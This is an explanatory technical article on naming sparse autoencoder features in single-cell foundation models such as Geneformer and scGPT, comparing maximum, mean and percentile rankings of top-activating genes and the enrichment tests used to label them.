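# Naming learned features by their top activations: maximum, percentile and top-gene rankings

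## What a feature is and what it means to label one

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal state of a larger one. That state is a list of numbers, nearly all of them non-zero, and the autoencoder converts it into a much longer list in which only a few entries are non-zero. Each entry in the longer list is a feature, and its value for a given input is the feature's activation. After training, features have index numbers but no names. To name one, a researcher usually ranks the inputs by the feature's activation and writes a short description, called a label, of what the top inputs have in common.

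Researchers developed the procedure mainly on language models, where an input is a piece of text. *Can sparse autoencoders make sense of gene expression latent variable models?* (Schuster, 2024) extended it to models trained on gene activity in single cells. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (Kendiukhov, 2026) then applied it to every layer of two such models, Geneformer and scGPT. In these models, an input is a gene inside a cell, and the label comes from a list of genes or a group of cells.

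### How the models take in a cell

Single-cell RNA sequencing measures each gene's expression in a cell by counting the gene's RNA transcripts. It typically detects a few thousand of some 20,000 genes per cell. Single-cell foundation models are large networks that learn from tens of millions of these expression profiles, and most use the transformer, the architecture behind language models. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* compares a single-cell transformer, which takes a cell as a set of gene tokens, to a language model, which takes a text as a sequence of word tokens. Unlike words, genes do not come in an order, so single-cell transformers need a workaround. *Single-cell foundation models* treats this problem as basic to the design.

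Geneformer orders the genes in each cell by ranking them. In *Scaling and quantization of large-scale foundation model enables resource-efficient predictions*, its developers, Chen, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), divide each gene's expression in the cell by the median of that gene's non-zero values across the training data, then sort the genes from highest to lowest. Suppose gene A has an expression of 50 and a median of 100, and gene B has an expression of 4 and a median of 1. The scaled values are 0.5 and 4, so B ranks first although A has 12.5 times as many transcripts. The scaling moves housekeeping genes, which nearly every cell expresses at a high level, down the list. It moves genes for transcription factors, proteins that turn other genes on or off, up the list in cells where those genes are unusually active. Genes that the sequencing did not detect are left out. A drawback of ranking,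 according to *Single-Cell Whole-Transcriptome Detection Expands the Observable RNA Space for AI Virtual-Cell Models*, is that it plays down absolute abundance and zero expression.

scGPT keeps the expression level as a separate quantity. It sorts the non-zero counts of a cell into bins, each with an equal share of the genes that the cell expresses. The model then turns the gene's identity into one vector and its bin into another and adds the two, a step that Kedzierska, Crawford and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-shot evaluation reveals limitations of single-cell foundation models*, set beside Geneformer's.

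After this, the two models work in much the same way. Each gene's vector passes through a stack of layers. Each layer mixes in information from the vectors of the other genes in the cell (the attention step) and adds its result to the gene's existing vector. The running sum is called the residual stream, and after each layer it holds one vector per gene per cell. The Geneformer version that Kendiukhov studied has 18 layers and vectors of 1,152 numbers; scGPT has 12 layers and vectors of 512. One gene in one cell is called a position and corresponds to a token in a text.

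Both models learn by filling in missing parts of their input. Chen and colleagues hide 15% of the genes in each cell and train Geneformer to identify each hidden gene from those that remain. (Kendiukhov lists next-token prediction as Geneformer's objective, which does not match the developers' account.) A model can succeed at this task only if its vector at a gene's position carries information about the genes around it.

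### Why single neurons are hard to name

Each of the 1,152 numbers is a neuron. Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity, so a researcher who collects the positions where one neuron is highest may not find a single concept to name. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons. Each concept is a direction that runs across many neurons, and each neuron takes part in many concepts.

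Superposition can be illustrated with two neurons and three concepts. Give the concepts the directions $u_1=(1,0)$, $u_2=(-\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$ and $u_3=(-\tfrac12,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$, which point 120 degrees apart. The first neuron has the value $-\tfrac12$ when either concept 2 or concept 3 is present alone, so its value cannot separate them. A measurement along $u_2$ does separate them, because it gives 1 for concept 2 and $-\tfrac12$ for either of the others. When concepts 2 and 3 are both present, the state is $(-1,0)$, and the measurement along each of their directions drops from 1 to $\tfrac12$. Superposition therefore causes little interference only if few concepts are present at once. A space with a thousand dimensions has room for many thousands of directions that are almost perpendicular to one another.

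Part of Kendiukhov's evidence that Geneformer does this comes from comparing the SAE's directions at each layer with the 50 main axes from singular value decomposition, a standard method that finds the directions along which the vectors vary most. Only 189 of 82,525 features, 0.2%, had a cosine above 0.7 with any of those axes, and the paper takes this as confirmation of massive superposition. But much of that result follows from geometry. If directions are perpendicular, the squares of their cosines with any one axis add up to at most 1, so no more than two of them can exceed 0.7. Fifty axes could then match about 100 of a layer's 4,608 features, roughly 2%, whatever the model had learned. The paper's ratio of more than 70 features per dimension is also weaker evidence than it seems, because it adds up 18 separate autoencoders. At any one layer the ratio is four, which Kendiukhov fixed before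 training. Superposition is still the working assumption behind SAEs, and a reasonable one, but the size of the dictionary does not measure how many concepts the model has.

### The sparse autoencoder step by step

Kendiukhov trained one SAE for each layer. Let $\mathbf{x}$ be the residual-stream vector at one position, with $d$ numbers ($d=1{,}152$ for Geneformer), and let $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ be the average of such vectors over the training positions. The encoder computes

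$$\mathbf{h} = W_{\text{enc}}(\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}.$$

$W_{\text{enc}}$ is a matrix of learned weights with $4d$ rows and $d$ columns, and $\mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}$ is a list of learned offsets, one for each row. The result $\mathbf{h}$ has $4d=4{,}608$ entries, one per feature. Entry $j$ is large when $\mathbf{x}$ has a large component in the direction of row $j$.

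The TopK step then keeps the $k=32$ largest entries of $\mathbf{h}$ and sets the other 4,576 to zero. The result, $\mathbf{h}_{\text{sparse}}$, holds the activations. A feature's activation can therefore be zero either because its direction was absent from the vector or because it was present but 32 others were stronger.

The decoder rebuilds the original vector from what is left:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{h}_{\text{sparse}} + \boldsymbol{\mu}.$$

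Column $j$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that feature $j$ contributes, so $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the average vector plus 32 directions, each multiplied by its activation. Kendiukhov rescales every column to length 1 after each training step. Without that constraint, the network could halve a feature's activation, double its column and produce the same output, so the size of an activation would mean very little.

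Training adjusts the weights to make the loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2,$$

the squared distance between the vector and its reconstruction. Nothing in this formula rewards a feature for matching a biological concept or for being easy to name. If features turn out nameable, that is a finding about the data and the model. The reconstruction is also incomplete. It accounts for between 77% and 85% of the variance at Geneformer's layers, and whatever lies in the remainder belongs to no feature and gets no label.

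An older design, used in the simplest SAE in Schuster, replaces TopK with a function that sets negative values to zero (ReLU) and adds a penalty to the loss, $\lambda\lVert\mathbf{z}\rVert_1$, where $\mathbf{z}$ is the list of activations, $\lVert\mathbf{z}\rVert_1$ is their sum and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. The number of active features then varies from input to input. In one SAE that Schuster trained on bone marrow data, 5,318 of 10,000 features were ever active, and a cell activated 186 of them on average.

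Schuster also tested SAEs on simulated data, where the true causes are known. Single features matched the observed variables and the hidden variables directly behind them almost perfectly, but did not match the original causes further back. TopK autoencoders in particular spread one variable over more features as the dictionary grew, so the same label can fit two features. Similarly, features 1023 and 4516 at layer 11 of Geneformer are both annotated "mitotic spindle microtubules". A feature's number identifies it only within its own layer. Kendiukhov found a close match at layer 1 for only 114 of the 4,608 features at layer 0.

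### From activations to a feature-by-gene matrix

Kendiukhov ran 2,000 K562 cells through Geneformer to get its activations. K562 is an immortalised line of human leukaemia cells, and these cells were the controls in a large gene-silencing experiment. Chen and colleagues left malignant cells and immortalised cell lines out of Geneformer's training data, which makes K562 an awkward choice. For scGPT, Kendiukhov used cells from immune tissue, kidney and lung.

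The K562 cells gave 4,056,351 positions. With 4,608 features, the table of activations for one layer has almost 19 billion entries, each for one feature, one gene and one cell. The TopK step leaves about 130 million of them non-zero, or one in 144. An average feature is therefore active at about 14 of the 2,000 or so genes in a cell, though individual features can be active at far more or far fewer. Most of the non-zero values are usually small, and a few much larger ones form a long upper tail. This tail is commonly observed in trained SAEs but, unlike the zeros, is not guaranteed by the equations.

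Nobody can read a table of that size, so the next step is to summarise over cells. Write $a_{j,g,c}$ for the activation of feature $j$ at gene $g$ in cell $c$, and $C_g$ for the set of cells in which gene $g$ occurs. The average is

$$M_{j,g} = \frac{1}{|C_g|}\sum_{c\in C_g} a_{j,g,c}.$$

The feature-by-gene matrix $M$ has one row per feature and one column per gene. Sorting a row gives that feature's top-activating genes. The made-up numbers below, much denser than real ones, show the calculation for a single feature. A dash marks a cell in which the gene was absent.

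| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Mean where present | Mean with absent as zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene A | 0 | 9.0 | 0 | 7.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Gene B | 2.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Gene C | – | – | 6.0 | – | 6.0 | 1.5 |

Gene C ranks first under one convention and last under the other. Kendiukhov ranks genes by "mean activation magnitude", which could describe either convention.

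*Residual-stream geometry of single-cell foundation models carries incremental gene-regulatory signal across tissues* applies the same average to scGPT's internal vectors, giving one vector per gene. Feeding those averaged vectors to an SAE would not reproduce $M$, because the TopK step selects different features for different cells, and averaging first removes the differences between cells.

### Activity at a gene and information about the cell

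The vector at a gene's position holds information about the rest of the cell as well as the gene, so a row of $M$ may not simply list the genes that a feature represents. Chen and colleagues measured both influences on Geneformer's vectors. Vectors for the same gene stayed close together across laboratory batches and well apart from those of other genes, so the gene's identity strongly affects the vector. But moving a gene to a different cell type changed its vector far more than storing the model's weights at much lower precision did. These measurements are of whole vectors, so an individual feature could depend on the gene, the rest of the cell, or both.

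Averaging a feature's activations for each gene can hide whether the feature responds to particular genes or to a type of cell. For example, a feature might have an activation of 5 at every gene in a dividing cell and 0 everywhere else, in a sample where one cell in ten is dividing. A housekeeping gene that occurs in all cells then gets a mean of 0.5, while a gene that occurs only in dividing cells gets a mean of 5. Cell-division genes rank highest, although the feature does not distinguish between genes.

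Schuster's SAEs avoid this ambiguity because they take one vector for each whole cell. Their table has no gene dimension, so the ranking is over cells.

### What a researcher claims with a label

A ranked list still has to be turned into a label in words. For genes, the words often come from the Gene Ontology, a public catalogue of terms for biological functions and processes, each listed with the genes that biologists have assigned to it. A list of genes that share a property is called a gene set, and researchers can name a feature after a gene set that overlaps heavily with its top genes.

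For feature 3717 at layer 0 of Geneformer, the genes with the highest mean activation include *CDK1*, *CDC20*, *DLGAP5* and *PBK*. Kendiukhov labels it "cell cycle (G2/M)", after the part of the cycle that leads into division. At minimum, the label means that in these K562 cells, the genes at which the feature was most active on average tend to have a role in cell division. This is true whether the feature responds to the genes themselves or to the dividing cells in which they occur.

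## What maximum activation, mean activation and percentile rank each measure

Kendiukhov chose the top genes of feature 3717 by their average activation. Ranking them by the highest single activation, or by the share of cells in which the feature is active, could have produced a different list and so a different label. The choice of statistic matters most for genes that occur in few cells and for features that are rarely active.

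### Definitions

As before, $a_{j,g,c}$ is the activation of feature $j$ at gene $g$ in cell $c$. Let $n_g$ be the number of cells in which gene $g$ occurs, and let $A_j$ be feature $j$'s largest activation at any gene in any cell. A feature fires at a position when its activation there is above zero.

| Statistic | Definition | What a high value means |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum activation | $\max_c a_{j,g,c}$ | The feature was very active at the gene in at least one cell |
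| Activation divided by the maximum | $a_{j,g,c}/A_j$ | The activation came close to the feature's record |
| Mean over occurrences | $\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_c a_{j,g,c}$ | The feature is often active at the gene, or very active in some cells |
| Total activation | $\sum_c a_{j,g,c}$ | The gene accounts for much of the feature's activity in the sample |
| Firing frequency | Share of the $n_g$ cells with $a_{j,g,c}>0$ | The feature is active in most cells that contain the gene |
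| Percentile rank | Share of a stated reference set with a lower activation | Most of the reference set is lower |

The mean equals the firing frequency multiplied by the average activation where the feature fires. Frequent weak activations and rare strong ones can therefore give the same mean. The total equals the mean multiplied by $n_g$, so it also depends on how common the gene is.

Comparing raw activations between features requires a common unit. Kendiukhov's SAEs have one because every decoder column has length 1. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) trained SAEs on the language model Claude 3 Sonnet and let the column lengths vary. It defined a feature's activation as the encoder's output multiplied by the length of the feature's decoder column. Under either method, an activation of 5 means the feature adds a vector of length 5 to the reconstruction.

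Templeton and colleagues illustrated each feature with passages from the 20 text inputs that activated it most. These passages show each word in context, so there is no need to average over all of the word's occurrences. But a gene can recur in thousands of cells, and ranking the top genes requires one number that summarizes each gene's activations.

### A worked example with three genes

Suppose a feature has the following activations at three made-up genes.

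| | Gene A | Gene B | Gene C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells in which the gene occurs | 2 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Activations | 9 and 0 | 4 in every cell | 8 in 100 cells, 0 in 900 |
| Maximum | **9** | 4 | 8 |
| Maximum divided by $A_j$ | **1** | 0.44 | 0.89 |
| Mean over occurrences | **4.5** | 4 | 0.8 |
| Total | 9 | **4,000** | 800 |
| Firing frequency | 50% | **100%** | 10% |
| Positions in the top 5% | 1 | 0 | **100** |

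The genes have 2,002 positions in total, so the top 5% is about 100 positions. The highest activations are the single 9 in gene A and the hundred 8s in gene C, so almost all of those positions are in gene C.

All of these rankings are correct. The feature reaches its highest value at A, but only in one cell. It is moderately active at B wherever B occurs. At C it is strongly active in a tenth of the cells and inactive in the rest, which could happen if it responded to C only in dividing cells. A biologist who wants to know what accompanies strong activation should look at C, even though C has the lowest mean activation.

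The other convention for the mean counts absent genes as zero. It divides every gene's total by the same number of cells, so it ranks the genes as the total does, with B first, then C, then A.

Many analyses of gene expression leave out genes that occur in too few cells. Requiring at least 10 cells here would remove gene A, which has both the highest maximum and the highest mean. Gene C would then have the highest maximum and gene B the highest mean. B would still have the highest total, and the top 5% would consist entirely of C. A high minimum cell count can also remove useful genes regardless of their activations, since a gene that occurs in only a few cells may be the best marker of a rare cell type.

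A less abrupt method pulls the averages of rare genes towards the feature's overall average, which is 2.4 in this example. Adding ten imaginary cells with that activation to each gene gives means of 2.75 for A, 3.98 for B and 0.82 for C. Gene A stays on the list but no longer ranks first. This method still requires choosing the number of imaginary cells, just as the earlier one requires choosing a minimum count.

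### Why the maximum depends on sample size

Adding data can raise a maximum but never lower it. If a feature's activation at some gene exceeds a value $t$ with probability $p$ in each cell, independently, the chance that the maximum over $n$ cells exceeds $t$ is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

Ranking genes by maximum activation favours common genes, other things being equal. If a feature has probability $p=0.001$ of activating strongly in each cell where a gene occurs, independently of other cells, the chance of at least one strong activation is 0.2% for a gene that occurs in two cells and 63% for a gene that occurs in 1,000, even though the feature behaves identically at both genes.

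The maximum also depends on a single cell. If the cell that gave gene A its maximum of 9 were damaged, or were really two cells stuck together, removing it would lower that maximum to 0. Gene C would keep its maximum of 8 even if 99 of its 100 strongest cells were removed.

Means do not grow with the sample in this way, but they are unreliable for rare genes. One more cell with an activation of 0 would lower A's mean from 4.5 to 3, below B's, while C's mean would still round to 0.80. When thousands of rare genes are ranked by mean, some will reach the top because their few cells happened to be unusual.

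Dividing by the maximum makes every scaled activation depend on the single largest one. If the maximum is 9, adding a cell with an activation of 18 halves all the existing scaled values, but it changes the percentile rank of an activation of 8 among all positions by only 0.05 percentage points.

### The reference set of a percentile

"The 95th percentile" means nothing until the author says which numbers it refers to. For positions, the main choice is whether to count zeros. The example has 901 zeros, 1,000 fours, 100 eights and one nine, which gives these percentile ranks:

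| Reference set | Activation of 4 | Activation of 8 | Activation of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 2,002 positions | 45.0 | 94.96 | 99.95 |
| The 1,101 non-zero positions | 0 | 90.8 | 99.9 |

The same activation of 4 is near the middle of one reference set and at the bottom of the other. Ties also affect how many positions a rule keeps. A rule that keeps every position with a percentile rank of at least 95 would keep only the 9 at gene A, since the eights rank just below 95. A rule that keeps the highest 5% of positions, including ties, would keep 101 positions.

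Researchers can also rank the entries of the feature-by-gene matrix $M$, in either of two directions. Ranking the genes within a feature shows where that feature is most active. Ranking the features within a gene shows which features are most active at that gene. The two can disagree, as in this small made-up matrix of mean activations:

| | Gene D | Gene E | Gene F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
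| Feature 2 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Feature 3 | 7 | 0 | 3 |

Gene D is the top gene of all three features, so it doesn't distinguish them. Feature 1 is the least active of the three at D and the most active at E. A label based on feature 1's row would start from D, and one based on the columns would start from E. The column ranking can also mislead, because a feature can rank first at a gene where every feature is barely active. One remedy is to require a high rank in both the row and the column.

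How often real features share their top genes depends on the SAE. *SAEs on AIDO.Cell* (2026) describes an SAE trained on activations from another single-cell model, AIDO.Cell, for a small set of blood cells. This SAE's feature-by-gene matrix also holds mean activations. 93% of feature pairs shared no top genes, so genes like D evidently did not dominate the lists. With 5,120 features, the other 7% is still more than 900,000 pairs.

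### What happens when most activations are zero

Kendiukhov's SAEs for Geneformer have 4,608 features, 32 of which are active at each position, so the average firing frequency is $32/4{,}608$, or 0.69%. A feature that fires at this rate is zero at more than 99% of positions, so its 99th percentile over all positions is zero, and any positive activation exceeds it. The SAEs for scGPT have 2,048 features, so the average is $32/2{,}048$, or 1.56%, and the 99th percentile of a feature that fires at that rate is above zero.

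| SAE | Active features per position | Average firing frequency | 99th percentile over all positions | Share of non-zero activations in the top 0.5% of positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneformer | 32 of 4,608 | 0.69% | 0 | 72% |
| AIDO.Cell | 32 of 5,120 | 0.63% | 0 | 80% |
| scGPT | 32 of 2,048 | 1.56% | Above 0 | 32% |

The last two columns describe a feature that fires at the average rate. For such a feature in Geneformer, the top 0.5% of positions contains nearly three quarters of all the positions where the feature fires, so it is not limited to extreme cases. In scGPT the same cut contains about a third. These fractions follow from the number of features in the SAE and the number it allows to be active, not from any biology.

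Features in larger SAEs fire even more rarely. Templeton and colleagues report that fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and their smallest SAE had 1,048,576 features. The average firing frequency was therefore below 0.03%, and for a feature that fires at that rate, even the 99.9th percentile over all tokens is zero. They omitted the zeros from their plots of a feature's activation distribution.

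Individual features' firing frequencies vary widely around the average. On Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing the features of language models, a feature that makes the model more likely to produce the word "levels" fires on 0.089% of tokens, and one that promotes "scale" fires on 1.190%. Another "scale" feature, from a different layer and an SAE with 131,072 features, fires on 0.003%. Only the feature at 1.190% fires on more than 1% of tokens, so it is the only one with a 99th percentile above zero. The feature at 0.003% would fire about 94 times in the site's sample of some 3.1 million tokens, so its top 20 examples would cover about a fifth of its activity.

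A feature that fires very rarely may be hard to interpret. In very wide SAEs, Templeton, Batson and Henighan describe a cluster of features that fire extremely rarely and have no obvious interpretation. These features took up most of the SAEs' capacity. A ranking still produces a top example for each of them, so it helps to check the firing frequency before reading the list.

A feature is called dead if it never fires in a sample, so whether it counts as dead also depends on sample size. Kendiukhov counted a feature as alive if it fired at least once in 100,000 held-out positions, while Templeton and colleagues used 10 million tokens. If a feature had a one-in-a-million chance of firing at each position, independently of the others, it would have about a 90% chance of never firing in the smaller sample and almost no chance of never firing in the larger one. Even with the larger sample, Templeton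 and colleagues found that roughly 2% of the features in their smallest SAE were dead, and 65% in their largest.

### What ranks keep and what they lose

A feature's percentile ranks stay the same if all its activations are multiplied by ten, replaced by their logarithms, or changed by any other transformation that preserves order. But taking logarithms can change how genes rank by mean activation. If every activation $a$ in the three-gene example becomes $\ln(1+a)$, the mean falls to 1.15 for gene A and 1.61 for gene B, so B overtakes A. Gene A still has the highest maximum, because the transformation preserves order.

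Percentile ranks help when units differ in range. *(tentatively) Found 600+ Monosemantic Features in a Small LM Using Sparse Autoencoders* takes the ten texts that most activate a certain feature and counts the neurons that exceed a threshold in all ten. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, the count was 3. A neuron with a small range could never pass this test, so the post then compared each neuron with its own 80th percentile, and 60 passed. Using percentiles removed the differences in range, but the threshold was still arbitrary, and the post leaves open where to set it.

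Every feature that fires has a top 1% of non-zero activations, even a feature that responds to nothing in particular. When two features are both at their 99th percentile, each is unusually high relative to its own activations, but they don't necessarily contribute equally to the model's internal state.

Ranks also discard the gaps between values. Three genes with mean activations of 10, 9 and 8 have the same ranks as three genes with means of 10, 1 and 1, apart from the tie. In the first case the feature is active at all three, and in the second it is close to being a single-gene feature. *SAEs on AIDO.Cell* uses a statistic that keeps this difference, the participation ratio:

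$$\mathrm{PR}_j = \frac{\left(\sum_g M_{j,g}^2\right)^2}{\sum_g M_{j,g}^4}.$$

The effective number of genes at which a feature is active is 2.9 when its mean activations are 10, 9 and 8, and 1.04 when they are 10, 1 and 1. The median over the 5,120 features was about 25 genes, and values ranged from a single gene to thousands. A fixed list of 20 genes would not show this variation because it would be the same length for every feature.

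Dividing by the maximum also preserves the gaps, but it can mislead readers about how common an activation level is. In the three-gene example, 5% of positions exceed half of the maximum, while 55% exceed two fifths of it, because gene B's thousand positions with an activation of 4 lie between the two thresholds. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* raises this issue with how Templeton and colleagues sampled examples from evenly spaced intervals of activation, and favors deciles, which each hold a tenth of the activations. An interval near the top can contain very few of a feature's activations and still take up as much of the page as one that contains most of them. The post calls for a curve showing how often a feature exceeds each percentage of its maximum. Readers could use such a curve to convert between percentages of the maximum and percentiles.

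### The fixed upper quantile in Network Dissection

Labelling by a fixed top percentage is older than the use of sparse autoencoders to interpret language models. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, used it to name units in image-recognition networks. Such a unit has one activation for each location in an image, so a location plays the part that a position plays in text or in a cell. For each unit $k$, they found the threshold $T_k$ that satisfies

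$$P(a_k > T_k) = 0.005,$$

where the probability runs over every location in every image of their data set. The cut is thus the top 0.5%, and the reference set is all locations, zeros included.

Human annotators had outlined objects, parts and materials in the images, and the full collection covered 1,197 concepts, including colours and textures. The method compares the region where a unit is at or above its threshold with the region each concept covers. The score for each concept is the area the two regions share, divided by the area that at least one of them covers. The method names the unit after the highest-scoring concept if that score exceeds 0.04.

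A threshold that marks only a small region can rule out broad concepts as names, however well the unit tracks them. If the marked region covers a share $\tau$ of all locations and the concept covers a share $q$, the score cannot exceed the smaller share divided by the larger. At $\tau=0.005$, a concept that covers more than 12.5% of the area therefore cannot reach a score of 0.04. At $\tau=0.04$, no concept is too broad to reach that score. The exact figures shift somewhat because the method scores each concept only on images that have labels of its type.

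In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) varied the share of top activations used to name each unit from 0.25% to 4%. Cuts below 0.5% produced fewer object detectors, and with looser cuts, more units were named after colours and textures. A unit that responded to paintings and one that responded to horses were both relabelled as detectors of the colour brown. They preferred the tight cut because it brings out what is specific to a unit. That is a reasonable aim, but "brown" also accurately described the wider range of activations.

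*Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) found similar shifts with cuts from 0.5% to 50%, and argues that the size of the region cannot fully explain them, since a larger region also overlaps more with small concepts. But a larger region also lowers the best score a small concept can reach, so size may explain more than the paper suggests. The paper attributes the shifts to units recognising different concepts at different levels of activation, and both effects could contribute.

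The cutoff need not be 0.5%. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, used the top 1% for the same purpose. They also used a maximum. To test whether a unit could recognise aeroplanes, they took its highest activation anywhere in an image as its value for that image. Locations in an image network form a fixed grid, so images of the same size all have the same number of chances to produce a high maximum. Genes occur in different numbers of cells, so those that occur in more cells have more chances.

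Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, gave the top-percentage cut a general definition that covers image units, neurons in language models and SAE features. Their function takes a list of activations and a share $\alpha$, and replaces each activation with 1 if it is at least a cut-off $b_\alpha$ and with 0 otherwise. The cut-off is the value that a share $\alpha$ of the activations reach or exceed, so $\alpha=0.05$ marks the top 5%. Network Dissection's cut corresponds to $\alpha=0.005$. The list can hold one activation per token, per location or per whole input, so the reference set has to be chosen before $\alpha$.

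Oikarinen and colleagues tune $\alpha$ separately for each way of scoring labels. They pick the value that works best on a small sample of units and apply it to the rest. They conclude that one value rarely suits all neurons and that turning activations into ones and zeros discards useful information.

The definition can also fail for sparse features. If a feature fires at 0.69% of positions and $\alpha$ is 0.05, no value of $b_\alpha$ meets the condition, because every positive threshold marks at most 0.69% of positions and a threshold of zero marks all of them. Software that computes the 95th percentile gets zero. The "greater than or equal to" in the definition then marks every position in the data set as highly active, while a strict "greater than" marks only the positions where the feature fires. Restricting the reference set to non-zero positions avoids the problem. The top 5% then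 means the strongest 5% of the positions where the feature fires, or about 1,400 of the four million K562 positions for a feature that fires at the average rate.

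## Naming a feature from its top-activating genes

Whether a feature is named after a gene set depends on how many of its top genes the researcher keeps and which genes were eligible for that list.

### The procedure in Kendiukhov's atlases

Kendiukhov labelled the features of Geneformer and scGPT in the same way and published them as two online atlases. He trained each layer's SAE for Geneformer on one million of the four million K562 positions. He trained each SAE for scGPT on all 3,561,832 positions in 3,000 cells from Tabula Sapiens, a collection of cells from many human organs. Of the 3,000 cells, 1,000 were immune cells of 43 types, and the rest came equally from kidney and lung.

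The scGPT figures average 1,187 genes per cell, just under the limit of 1,200 that Kendiukhov set. Genes entered the model in order of expression, highest first, so the limit probably excluded the weakly expressed genes in most cells. A gene that never ranks among a cell's first 1,200 cannot appear on any scGPT feature's list.

The labelling then had five steps:

1. Discard features that never fire in 100,000 held-out positions.
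2. Average each remaining feature's activation at each gene, and keep the 20 genes with the highest averages.
3. Compare those 20 genes with the gene sets in five databases, using a one-sided Fisher's exact test.
4. Correct the results for the number of tests, and keep the overlaps that are still significant.
5. Choose a label from the gene sets that remain.

The first database is the Gene Ontology, from which Kendiukhov used only the biological process terms. KEGG and Reactome list the genes in known pathways, which are chains of reactions or signals inside cells. STRING records which proteins interact, and TRRUST records which genes each transcription factor regulates.

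Kendiukhov gives no rule for the fifth step. The supplement assigns a top database to each annotated feature at layer 11, which suggests the most significant gene set supplied the label. The top database was the Gene Ontology for 1,456 features, Reactome for 785, KEGG for 278, and STRING or TRRUST for the other 64. But some labels, such as "MAPK/TGFβ signaling", look more like summaries of several gene sets than names of single sets.

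*Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (Kendiukhov, 2026) describes a different procedure for the same Geneformer SAEs. It ranks genes by the cosine similarity between a feature's decoder direction and each gene's embedding, the vector by which the model represents that gene. It then tests the top 50 genes against three databases instead of five. This ranking doesn't use activations, so a gene could rank first even if the feature never fires on it.

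The two papers report similar annotation rates. In the atlas, 52.1% of all live features at layer 5 are annotated, compared with 53.8% in the later paper of the 4,065 features that fire at least once in every thousand positions. The two procedures may agree, or both papers may have used the same labels and described their origin differently. Anyone who reuses a label should check which gene list it came from.

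### How many features passed

A feature counts as annotated if at least one gene set passes the test.

| | Geneformer | scGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Features in the atlas | 82,525 | 24,527 |
| Annotated features | 43,241 | 7,595 |
| Annotation rate | 52.4% | 31.0% |
| Lowest and highest rate at any layer | 45.4% and 58.6% | 28.7% and 33.9% |

Kendiukhov counts 336,067 enrichments for Geneformer, each pairing one feature with one gene set, or about eight per annotated feature. The total excludes the 3,924 STRING matches, and 89% of it comes from the Gene Ontology and Reactome.

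Kendiukhov suggests that scGPT's rate is lower because it encodes expression in a way that spreads information more evenly over the features. The comparison cannot establish this, because the two atlases also differed in their cells, the number of features per layer and the limit on the number of genes. A fairer comparison would use the same cells and genes for both models.

Geneformer's rate also varies by layer. It falls from 58.6% at layer 0 to 45.4% at layer 8, rises to 56.2% at layer 11 and ends at 47.0% at layer 17. Kendiukhov attributes the dip to intermediate computations that no single biological term describes. The rate would also fall if the SAEs separated concepts less cleanly in those layers, so the rate alone isn't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

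### The enrichment test and its background

Fisher's exact test gives the probability that a random list of genes would overlap a gene set at least as much as the real list does. Suppose that 4 of a feature's 20 genes belong to a pathway of 200 genes. The random genes come from a pool called the background. If the background has $N$ genes and includes the whole pathway, the p-value is

$$p=\sum_{i=4}^{20}\frac{\binom{200}{i}\binom{N-200}{20-i}}{\binom{N}{20}}.$$

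Each term in the sum is the share of all possible 20-gene lists that contain exactly $i$ pathway genes. The table shows how the answer changes with the background.

| Genes in the background | Pathway genes among them | Overlap expected by chance | p-value for an overlap of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 200 | 0.2 | 0.00004 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 0.4 | 0.0006 |
| 2,000 | 200 | 2 | 0.13 |
| 2,000 | 20 | 0.2 | 0.00003 |

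An overlap of four genes is strong evidence when the background is 20,000 genes, but unremarkable when the background is 2,000 genes that include the whole pathway. If the smaller background instead leaves out pathway genes at the same rate as other genes, the p-value hardly changes. The choice of background therefore matters most for pathways whose genes are nearly all active in the cells under study, such as protein synthesis in a fast-growing cell line.

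The background should contain every gene that could have reached the list. For Geneformer, those are the genes that sequencing detected in at least one of the K562 cells, since an undetected gene has no position. An average cell had 2,028 detected genes. The full number is higher because different cells express different genes, but it is still smaller than the whole genome, so a background of 2,000 genes would be too strict and one of 20,000 too lenient.

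Kendiukhov reports the test, its direction and the correction, but not the background, so the p-values, and therefore the 52.4%, are hard to interpret. The range of possible backgrounds is even wider for scGPT, whose vocabulary has about 60,700 genes. Using all of them as the background would lower the p-value in the example to 0.0000005.

Some of Kendiukhov's other results suggest that not just any gene list could pass the test. Of the 189 features that lined up with a main axis of variation, only 27 (14.3%) had an enrichment. Among the few layer-0 features with a close match in four to ten layers, the rate was 3.7%. A direct check would be to run the same test on random lists of 20 genes drawn from those detected in K562 cells. The share that passed would be the baseline for the 52.4%.

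### Correcting for thousands of tests

With thousands of gene sets, some overlaps will have small p-values by luck. Kendiukhov used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which aims to keep false results to 5% of those that pass. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

$$p_{(i)}\le 0.05\,\frac{i}{m},$$

where $i$ is the position in the sorted list. That p-value and all the smaller ones pass.

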